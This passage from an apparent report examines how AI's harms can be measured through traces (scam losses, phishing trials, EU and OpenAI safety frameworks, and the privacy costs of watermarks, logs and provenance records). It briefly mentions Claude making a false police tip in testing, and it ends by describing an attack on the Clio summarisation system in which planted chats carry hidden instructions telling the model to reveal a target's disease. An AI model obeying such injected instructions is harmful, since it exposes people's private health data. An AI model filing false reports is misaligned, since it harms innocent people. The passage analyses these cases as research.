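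Those amounts were forecasts. OpenAI says the network was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but the scammers' unverified messages refer to hundreds of targets, many of whom may have paid nothing. In the one demand that OpenAI reproduces, the scammers told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at recent exchange rates it is about $1,200.

Even a verified total would not show what AI contributed. OpenAI believes targeted advertising was a key reason people responded. Among other tasks, ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, which a bilingual employee could have done at greater expense.

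In the second operation, "False Witness", scammers posed as law firms that could recover money for people who had already been defrauded. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets. Their inputs suggest that individual victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI again could not verify this. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms had issued public warnings about the scam, which is outside evidence that it reached people.

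One of the operation's websites imitated the IC3, and its complaint button led to a Telegram account run by the impersonators. A loss reported there would not appear in the FBI's statistics. Other losses may be counted twice. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams involving cryptocurrency, with losses of $1.4 billion, but says the total may include money victims lost in the original scam.

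### What the FBI counts as AI-related

In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that it labelled as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The label means only that the complaint refers to AI. A complaint about a fake investment that promised profits from an "AI trading program" would qualify even if the scammers never used AI. Such complaints could account for much of the $893 million, because investment scams make up 71% of it.

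The label also misses cases in which the victim did not notice the use of AI. Someone who gets a call from a cloned voice can phone the real relative and learn that the call was fake, but the recipient of a well-written email has no similar way to find out whether a chatbot wrote it. The label therefore probably captures faked voices and videos better than text.

Business email compromise gives a rough idea of how many AI-assisted cases are missing from the FBI's count. Victims mentioned AI in only 135 of the 24,768 complaints, or about 0.5%. If AI wrote the emails in 14% of these cases, as it did in Barracuda's collection, then about 3,470 cases involved AI and victims mentioned it in only about one in 26 of them. The true ratio could be quite different, because Barracuda detected attempted attacks and the FBI hears mostly about successful ones.

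The FBI similarly takes the gap between AI-related investment losses ($632 million) and all investment losses ($8.6 billion) as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. This is probably true, but the gap isn't proof, because many of the other scammers may not have used AI.

AI-related complaints have an average loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Dividing the FBI's losses by its complaint counts for each type of crime shows that this is partly a matter of which crimes are in the group:

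| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Average loss when the complaint mentions AI | Average loss in all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 (6.0%) | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 135 (0.5%) | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Tech support | 574 (1.2%) | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Romance | 626 (2.7%) | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| All complaints | 22,364 (2.2%) | $39,900 | $20,700 |

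Investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI, make up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Victims who mentioned AI lost more than the average investment scam victim but less than the average romance scam victim. The difference for business email compromise is based on 135 complaints, so a few very large thefts could explain it. The FBI's breakdown also covers only about 60% of the AI-related complaints.

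The FBI did not use the AI label in its figures for 2023 and 2024, so the data cannot yet show a trend. Any later trend will partly reflect how often people suspect AI.

### Payments to sellers of AI tools

Cryptocurrency payments are recorded on public ledgers, so analysts can sometimes see what scammers receive and what they spend it on. Chainalysis, a company that traces such payments, identified known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency, including software for swapping faces in video, according to Investment Executive. Scam operations linked to an AI vendor took in an average of $3.2 million, compared with $719,000 for those without a link, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*.

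This is the most direct comparison of takings with and without AI, and it doesn't rely on what victims noticed. But it could show a large gap even if AI tools had no effect on takings, as long as gangs that already earned more were more likely to buy them. In a hypothetical market, 100 large gangs earn $4 million each and 900 small ones earn $500,000 each, whatever tools they use. If 80% of the large gangs and 5% of the small ones buy AI tools, the buyers average $2.74 million and the others $580,000. That ratio of 4.7 is slightly higher than the one Chainalysis found.

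Large gangs also make more payments, which gives Chainalysis more chances to spot a payment to an AI vendor. But scammers who pay for ChatGPT with a credit card, or run a free model on their own computers, end up in the group without AI links. If AI does raise takings, counting them there makes the gap look smaller than it is.

Daily figures suggest that scam operations with AI links made more money mainly because they received more payments, rather than larger ones. Tom's Hardware reports daily revenue of $4,838 for operations with AI links and $518 for those without. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports 35.1 transfers a day against 3.89, about nine times as many. If these are comparable averages, each transfer was worth about $138 with AI links and $133 without.

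The Next Web concludes that AI lets the same operation reach more people and get more of them to pay. The payments are consistent with that, but equally consistent with larger gangs having more staff. They can't show the share of contacted people who paid, because the blockchain doesn't record those who never paid, and because one victim can make many transfers.

A better test would compare each gang's income before and after it first bought AI tools with the income of similar gangs that had not yet bought any. Even then, a gang might buy the tools because it was already expanding. Researchers would also need to wait for revised income estimates. Chainalysis first estimated total scam payments for 2024 at $9.9 billion and later raised the figure as it identified more of the scammers' accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025*.

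### Trials of response rates

Experiments can remove the problem of richer gangs buying better tools, because the researchers decide who receives which message. Three trials measured how many people clicked on a link in a simulated phishing email:

| Trial | People | Ordinary phishing | AI-written | Written or designed by human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails* | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
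| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 4.1% | 3.7% generic, 10.4% personalised | 24.2% |

In the earliest trial, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), human-designed emails clearly did better than AI-written ones. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found no difference between the two. In this trial, an automated tool researched each participant online, and a language model wrote a personalised email. But each group had only about 25 people, so if the measured click rate was 54%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

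The participants had also signed up at or around universities, told the researchers their field of work and agreed to receive what they thought were marketing emails, so they may have been unusually willing to click. The comparison between 12% and 54% doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the ordinary phishing emails were not personalised.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic trial, run as part of a university's security training. Generic emails did about equally well whether a person or an AI wrote them. People clicked on 330 of the 3,177 personalised AI emails that arrived, or 10.4% (the researchers report 10.0% because they divide by the number sent). Emails personalised by hand did more than twice as well, but the researchers sent only 100 of them.

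They conclude that AI personalisation nearly triples the click rate, but part of that increase comes from differences in who received the emails. The personalised ones went only to people with public information online, while most of the generic ones seem to have gone to other people, who clicked less. Among people with a little public information, the click rates were 12.7% for personalised AI emails and 7.6% for generic AI ones. Among people with the most, the rates were 6.3% and 5.6%. The generic groups in these comparisons were probably small, so the effect of personalisation is uncertain.

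The difference in labour is much clearer. Writing the 100 emails by hand took nearly 12 hours and produced 24 clicks. In 12 hours, the automated system could write about 960 emails on a single graphics processor, at about three cents each. At a click rate of 10%, those emails would produce about 96 clicks, so a scammer could get more clicks with AI even though each email is less convincing.

The researchers had the university's spam filter let all the emails through. When they tested the filter separately, it flagged only one of 3,949, so filtering might not have changed the result much. The trials may also understate what AI can do now, because Heiding and colleagues used models from 2024 and Czybik and colleagues used fairly small open-weight ones.

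For long conversations, the main evidence is a week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues. They told 22 participants that they would chat with two people, but one was a language model. The participants trusted the model significantly more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human operator's. The difference is large, but the study was small, and agreeing to a request in an experiment is very different from handing over one's savings. None of the four trials measured financial losses, and a victim who clicks may still become suspicious before paying.

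### Losses before and after ChatGPT

If AI had greatly increased scam losses, they should have started to grow faster. Losses reported to the FBI grew about 2.5 times in two years, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that period. Losses then grew more slowly, roughly doubling over the next three years to $20.9 billion in 2025.

This trend makes it unlikely that AI has both spread widely among scammers and multiplied their takings by 4.5. If scammers responsible for half of all losses had adopted AI with that effect, total losses would have risen to 2.75 times their 2022 level from AI alone. But a smaller effect is still possible. AI could have added 20% to losses while better fraud controls or a slower spread of cryptocurrency scams held them down. Reported losses also depend on how many victims come forward.

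The evidence for higher volume is therefore good, at least for email. The evidence for reach is weaker, because Barracuda's figures cover only the emails it detected, and OpenAI's figures for targets come from the scammers. The FBI's $893 million in losses is based on what victims mentioned, so the true total for scams involving AI could be higher or lower. It also doesn't measure how much AI added to losses.

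AI may also make scams more profitable without increasing any victim's loss. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam compounds, mostly survivors of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, managers stepped in to extract the money, while 87% of the staff found targets and gained their trust. Language models could do much of the work of those staff. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, but this comes from an economic model, not from scammers' accounts. If automation cuts costs enough, gangs could afford to pursue people with little money, and total losses could rise even as the average loss fell.

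## How traces enter a risk assessment

AI wrote about half of the spam that Barracuda detected in April 2025. But a risk assessor needs to know how much more money people lost than they would have if spammers had no AI. This difference is AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Traces can help estimate marginal risk, but only alongside a comparison with what would have happened without AI. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models requires monitoring but not this comparison.

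### Why the AI share does not give the added harm

Suppose scammers without AI send 1,000,000 messages. If 1% of the messages get a reply, 2% of the people who reply end up paying, and each of them loses $500, the total loss is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × $500 = $100,000

Suppose AI writes half of the messages and nothing else changes. The total is still $100,000, so AI has added no harm, even though people who answered AI-written messages lost $50,000. If AI instead lets the scammers send a million extra messages with the same success, it again writes half of the messages, but the total doubles and AI has added $100,000.

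| What AI changes | AI share of messages | Total loss | Loss added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only who writes half of the messages | 50% | $100,000 | $0 |
| Volume doubles, with the same reply and payment rates | 50% | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Volume doubles, but the reply rate falls to 0.5% | 50% | $100,000 | $0 |
| AI writes a tenth of the original messages, and 3% of those get a reply | 10% | $120,000 | $20,000 |

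The reply rate could halve if most of the extra messages went to people the scammers had already contacted. The FBI's $893 million in AI-related losses is like the $50,000 in the first case because it includes losses in which AI was mentioned, whether or not AI caused them.

The answer also depends on the baseline. If AI doubled the volume but the scammers could immediately switch to an open-weight model, banning them from ChatGPT would prevent none of the added $100,000. A government deciding how to respond to AI in general needs to compare the outcome with what would happen without AI, while a company deciding whether to release one model also needs to compare it with what would happen if people used the other models available.

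OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for managing severe risks, uses "marginal risk" in the second sense. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided this does not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and it stays more protective than the rival.

### Designs that separate cause from presence

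The best estimate of what would have happened without AI comes from random assignment, as in the phishing trials and the ICML experiment on peer review. Nobody can ethically run such a trial with real fraud or real election propaganda. Economists often use other designs when they can't run a trial, but these designs are rare in research on AI's harms. In their literature review, Lai and colleagues found two publications that proposed ways to measure impact across society, such as studying the aftermath of sudden policy changes.

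One design compares a group before and after AI arrives with a similar group that did not get it:

effect = (change in the group with AI) − (change in the group without AI)

If reported scam losses rise from $10 million to $16 million in a country where a voice-cloning tool launches, and from $10 million to $14 million in a similar country without it, the tool's estimated effect is $2 million, the difference between the two increases. Kusumegi and colleagues used this design to compare visitors who reached arXiv from Bing and from Google, before and after Bing added a chatbot. The design assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

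Lai and colleagues suggest a before-and-after study of court cases that relied on media evidence, to see whether faked evidence increases wrongful convictions. A change in policing over the same years could look like an effect of AI, so cases without media evidence would make a useful comparison group.

A second design uses staggered access, where people get a tool at different times and those still waiting serve as the comparison. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Access raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. The design assumes that the company did not give early access to agents who were about to improve anyway, and that agents with the tool did not affect those without it.

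A company could launch a voice-cloning tool country by country in random order and compare reports of impersonation fraud in countries that have the tool with reports in those still waiting. But a scammer in one country can call victims in another, so the tool might affect the waiting countries too. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 could not support this kind of study, because everyone got each version on the same day.

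Bans and outages do the opposite by taking AI away. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used data on over 36,000 users and found instead that less experienced developers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

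This design assumes that nothing else changed in Italy at the same time and that the ban reduced AI use. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians quickly turned to tools to get around the block. Traces can help test the second assumption, since a classifier could check whether the AI-written share of Italian code fell. Studying a ban also measures the effect of losing a tool people were used to, which may differ from the effect of never having had it.

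The remaining design matches AI items with similar human ones, as Mao and colleagues did with code from the same projects. It assumes the paired items differ in no other way that matters, and it depends heavily on correct labels. Suppose half of all scams use AI, and the average loss is $150 with AI and $100 without. If tracing identifies only half of the AI scams, the rest are counted in the "human" group and raise its average to about $117. The measured difference is then about $33 instead of $50.

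Comparing matched AI and human messages also doesn't measure harm from greater volume. If AI doubles the number of scam messages and each works as well as a human-written one, the comparison shows no difference, even if the extra messages cost victims another $100,000.

### From evidence to decisions

Assessors can use traces to check a forecast made before release. Suppose a company predicted that AI would double both the number of scam messages and the losses from them. If losses stayed flat even though a trace found twice as many messages, the company was wrong about how many of the extra messages would succeed. It should then revise that step of its model rather than the whole forecast.

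They can also use traces to set priorities. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies what people use AI for and use the answers to decide where regulators should focus. In one of their examples, many employers screen job applications with the same few AI systems, so a bias in one system could keep an applicant from getting jobs at many companies. The prevalence of this use is itself evidence of risk, because the risk comes from so many employers relying on the same system. But ranking uses by how common they are would put a rare, very dangerous use near the bottom.

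Finally, a trace can trigger action, and experience in other industries suggests that deciding on the action in advance helps. Stein and colleagues note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective steps. Accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries, so monitoring alone is evidently not enough.

### What the EU code and company frameworks require

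The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. One way they can comply is by following a voluntary code of practice, which 13 independent experts wrote, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

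The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers severe risks. Its chairs expected its duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign it agree to monitor their models after release. They must consider a list of example methods, but do not have to use every one. The methods include searching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use, and analysing logs with the help of watermarks and metadata.

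The chapter calls for information about a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Because of the "and/or", a company could comply by collecting a great deal of information about how people use its model, without measuring any effects.

Before releasing a model, a company must explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, and list foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model's use changes materially, or if there is a serious incident or near miss. For its most capable models, it must also provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. A company could list a trace as one of the conditions, such as finding code from its model in malware that has shut down a hospital.

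Serious incidents have their own deadlines:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Companies must report even if they only have good reason to suspect that their model caused the harm, which is sensible because proving causation could take years. But the deadline runs from the day the company learns of its model's involvement. Anthropic found Claude's false police tip ten weeks after the event. If a serious incident went unnoticed for that long, a report could arrive nearly three months after the event and still meet the deadline. The code partly addresses this with an instruction to look for incidents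 in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies mainly on tests of what a model can do. It lists monitoring as one of several possible safeguards, meant to catch malicious users before they cause unacceptable harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the company applied the framework and concluded from its evaluations that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards.

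A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, gives traces a clearer role. It lists post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for risk assessments. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices align with the EU code and a California law on advanced AI.

### OpenAI's change on persuasion

Until April 2025, OpenAI tested its models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It then removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These investigations produced the reports on Rybar and the other influence operations.

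OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. The harm is "net new", meaning that people could not cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
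5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

The company concluded that persuasion did not qualify, but it did not go through the criteria one by one. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for recording where content came from.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes several critics of OpenAI's decision to give persuasion lower priority. Oren Etzioni, who had questioned the fanfare around GPT-2 six years earlier, called the decision a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, argued that it ignores people for whom persuasion may be especially dangerous, such as children and people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies giving a risk lower priority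 just as their models seem to be approaching it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI did not even make persuasion a "research category", its label for risks that need more study before it can track them.

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, defended the decision. He said persuasion is hard to test before release and harder to define than the risk of a chemical attack or a cyberattack. The evidence from influence operations partly supports him, because an item's reach has depended heavily on who published it, and no test of a model can measure that.

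But monitoring cannot fully replace the tests either. In its reports, OpenAI rates how far an operation spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Some persuasion also happens entirely within a chat. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A chatbot could presumably also move people towards false beliefs in private, leaving no published text to trace. A controlled test could at least detect a new model that is much more persuasive in conversation than its predecessors.

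The framework also has no threshold for how much observed influence would put persuasion back on OpenAI's list. OpenAI reviews the list periodically and when it learns significant new information, but a threshold would make relying on monitoring easier to defend. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

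Others do treat manipulation as a risk to assess. Some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of the EU code made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. The final version requires every signatory to assess four risks, including "harmful manipulation", even if the company's own framework doesn't track it. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

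### Late evidence and rare disasters

Traces appear only after people have used a model, which may be too late to prevent the worst harms. A record without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that one is unlikely. If a model had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be a 73% chance of three years passing without one (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In its framework, OpenAI calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks but notes that new severe risks may need safeguards against harms that have never happened.

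This is a good reason to keep testing models before release, but tests have gaps too and are not enough on their own. Stein and Dunlop (2024) point out in *Safe beyond sale* that developers cannot reliably anticipate many harms, such as those that arise when two AI systems interact.

Traces can also show whether people are attempting a predicted kind of harm before anyone succeeds. For example, someone planning a major AI-assisted cyberattack would have to seek help from a model, build a tool and try it on a target. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. After 100 attempts, there is still about a 90% chance that no disaster has occurred, but investigators may already have found the failed tools. That would be a strong reason to tighten safeguards, which is why the EU code's attention to near misses is valuable.

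Finding no attempts is reassuring only if the search would probably have found some had they occurred. If monitoring catches one attempt in ten, it would miss all of 20 attempts about 12% of the time, but would almost never miss all of 100. This assumes that every attempt is equally easy to spot. Skilled attackers probably leave fewer traces and are more likely to succeed, so monitoring could give much less warning than this. Traces may give no warning of a harm that one careful person could cause at the first attempt.

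### What developers publish

Outsiders can check a company's risk assessment only if the company publishes enough evidence. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 183 sources published after release, most of them by third parties. They scored how much detail these gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). Developers averaged 0.72 and third parties 2.62.

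Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers collected the sources. They scored a developer's report 0 on any topic it left out, but found third-party papers by searching for evaluations on these topics. This difference is less likely to explain the decline in companies' own reporting. Meta's reporting on bias scored 3 for its early Llama models but 1 for Llama 4. Reporting on environmental impact fell across the industry after the third quarter of 2023, and one interviewee said companies stayed silent to avoid looking bad.

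The study did not cover effects on society after release, which are harder to measure than anything it scored. Tanjaya and Pratt found that model providers collect some information on these effects but generally do not share it. Some of the data belongs to the businesses that build applications on the models, and privacy rules or competition may keep those businesses from sharing it. Providers may also fear legal trouble if they document harm.

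An interviewee from a for-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies often run social impact evaluations only if these help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. The EU code requires more reporting, but mostly to regulators. Companies give their full risk reports to the AI Office and must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

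## What tracing costs in privacy

Finding out who did something, and why, generally takes more personal data than counting how often it happens. Researchers can estimate how much of the web was written by AI without knowing who published any page. But to learn that one ChatGPT user had generated the Rybar tweets, OpenAI's investigators had to read that user's private conversations. The usual privacy protections work well for common uses of AI, but they tend to hide the rare misuse that investigators most want to find.

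### Public text and named authors

Word statistics need the least personal data. Holzwarth and colleagues' 89% estimate depends on how many papers contain certain words, so deleting every author's name wouldn't change it. Names matter when researchers compare groups. For example, Daniotti and colleagues used first names to infer developers' gender. These inferences were new information about the developers, even though their names and code were already public.

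A classifier can run on the same public text, but it labels each item, and many items have a named author. Even a low error rate adds up for people whose work is checked often. If a classifier has a false positive rate of 0.5% and its errors are independent, a student who submits 40 essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. In practice, the errors probably fall repeatedly on the few students whose style resembles AI text. Checking unpublished work also means sending it to the detection company.

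A developer's full commit history can reveal even more, including their working hours, how heavily they use AI, and which of their changes introduced a security flaw. Daniotti and colleagues published only averages, but an employer could run a similar classifier on job applicants' public code and rank the applicants by the result.

### Identity in signed metadata

A signed record only has to name the generator to help trace an AI picture, but C2PA records can contain much more. SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Identity Assertions and the Privacy Risks of Content Credentials* lists camera serial numbers and optional links to verified social media profiles and government-issued identity. Anyone with the file can read this information. Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, told Fortune (2025) that people who see C2PA as a labelling system may overlook "all of the layers of identifiable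 information" in it.

Most of these details are meant to help photographers prove that their pictures are real. But even a basic record includes the time of creation. At SynthID's rate of roughly half a billion items a day, a company that knew the exact second a picture was created would have to search only about 6,000 items to find the user who made it.

C2PA (2025) describes the standard as opt-in and lists privacy and human rights among its design requirements. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explains how people could sign files anonymously or under a pseudonym. This would help people who fear retribution for filming a protest or reporting corruption.

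However, opting out may have drawbacks. Kaye and Dixon (2025) warn in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* that a file can seem less trustworthy just because it has no record. If platforms start to favour files with a verified origin, which Paquin considers likely, a protester who leaves a video unsigned may reach fewer people. In *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, the human rights organisation WITNESS examines how provenance systems could increase surveillance of journalists and human rights defenders. Its analysis is based on scenarios of what could happen without the right safeguards, so it doesn't measure how many people have been harmed.

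### Watermarks that carry a user number

An ordinary watermark shows which company's technology marked an output, but not who asked for it. A company could make its watermarks identify the user too. SynthID's 136-bit hidden message for images has ample room for a user number, since 33 bits are enough to give everyone on Earth a different one (2³³ is about 8.6 billion). For text, a company could give each account its own watermark key, then test a passage against every key to find the account that generated it.

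Testing so many keys requires a longer passage. With one key, a score of z ≈ 4.2 is strong evidence, but with a million accounts, about 11 innocent ones would reach it by chance. Raising the threshold to z = 6 reduces the expected number of innocent matches to about 0.001. A passage with 65% favoured tokens then has to be about 400 tokens long instead of 200, so the test can work on a one-page letter but not on a tweet.

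Suppose a civil servant asks a chatbot to rewrite a complaint about corruption so that her colleagues won't recognise her style. She sends the complaint to a newspaper and deletes the chat. Once the chatbot company has erased its copy, it can't find her by searching its logs. But if the text carries a user number, the company can still identify her as long as it keeps the list linking numbers to accounts, and a court could order it to identify her. A dissident would face the same risk from any government that could compel the company to cooperate.

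The same feature would help investigators connect propaganda articles to an operator whose logs are gone. But a user number doesn't help estimate prevalence, because a mark that identifies only the company is enough.

### How long companies keep chats

OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it, according to the company's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It also removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and for some business customers it never stores them. Legal exceptions apply to all of these practices, and security exceptions also apply to deleted chats. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, and the company completed 739,248 of them at least in part.

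Deleting records is the simplest way to protect privacy, since a company can't leak or hand over what it no longer has. But deletion can erase evidence before anyone knows to look for it. If Anthropic had erased its test logs after 30 days, the record of Claude's false police tip would have been gone about six weeks before the company discovered the tip. Deletion by users can also bias the remaining records, because people with something to hide have more reason to delete their chats.

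### The New York Times case

That possible bias was behind the best-known dispute over AI logs. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, partly over whether ChatGPT reproduces their articles. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* reports that a court ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to start preserving its output logs. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) explains that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

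The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose data OpenAI never stores. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats, except for the outputs of certain accounts, ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement with the news organisations. OpenAI kept the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A chat that someone in Ohio deleted in June 2025 could therefore still have been stored after July began. OpenAI said in October 2025 that only a small legal and security team could access the data.

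The two sides also fought over how many chats the news organisations could see. The news organisations first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that they later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI then proposed to search those chats itself and hand over only the relevant ones. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and District Judge Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

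The court relied on three safeguards: the reduced number of chats, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting how the lawyers could use the data. Stein also considered the users' privacy interests weaker than those in an earlier case about secret wiretaps, because ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily.

Reducing the number of logs protects heavy users less than it seems. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs. If the total is 20 billion, the sample contains one in every 1,000, and a person with 1,000 logged chats has a 63% chance of having at least one in the sample.

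Heavy redaction protects users, but it can also remove the words that would show whether ChatGPT had copied an article. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*, report that Judge Wang told OpenAI it had redacted far too much of the ChatGPT logs and had to redo the work quickly.

*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary, objects that nobody asked or notified the users. The commentary refers to 20 million people, but 20 million chats could come from far fewer. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

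Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organisations have since asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content. If OpenAI did have these tools, it could already do something close to the output search that researchers proposed in 2023 for catching paraphrased AI text.

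### Police requests and human reviewers

Governments also ask for logs. In the United States, OpenAI (2025) requires a subpoena, court order or warrant before it discloses account details, and a warrant or its equivalent for the content of chats, with an exception for emergencies. Requests have risen quickly:

| Period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
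| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Requests for content rose elevenfold in a year and a half, although user growth may explain part of that. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content in response to 62 of the 75 requests, covering 84 accounts, a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. But these categories don't separate requests about a known suspect from requests to identify who generated a particular text, and the latter could require searching many people's chats.

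OpenAI makes far more reports on its own initiative. In the first half of 2026, it sent 126,597 reports about suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. Private litigants can also request user data. OpenAI (2026) says it notifies users before disclosing their data to litigants, where the law allows and notice is appropriate.

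Investigators sometimes read chats without any outside request. OpenAI's account of the campaign against Sanae Takaichi described what one user privately asked ChatGPT to do. Few people would defend that user's privacy, but investigators sometimes have to read a suspicious account's chats to find out whether its user is innocent. Anthropic's safety staff can also trace results to accounts, but the company says employees can't access raw conversations through its research summaries.

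Users may not expect other people to read their chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

### Whether published summaries leak

Clio, which uses AI models to summarise groups of conversations, drops any group that is too small, but readers can sometimes infer what was dropped from the groups that remain. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations sorted by the user's frustration. If the published shares are 70% "low" and 29% "medium", a reader can work out that the one missing conversation was "high".

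Annamalai and colleagues designed a more deliberate attack and tested it on their own copy of Clio, with a minimum group size of 50:

1. The attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the target's disease.
2. The attacker submits 49 chats that resemble the target's. Each contains hidden instructions telling the summarising model to reveal the disease.
3. If Clio puts the target's chat in the same group, the group reaches 50 and survives. Otherwise, Clio drops it.
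4. The attacker looks for the disease in the published description of the group.

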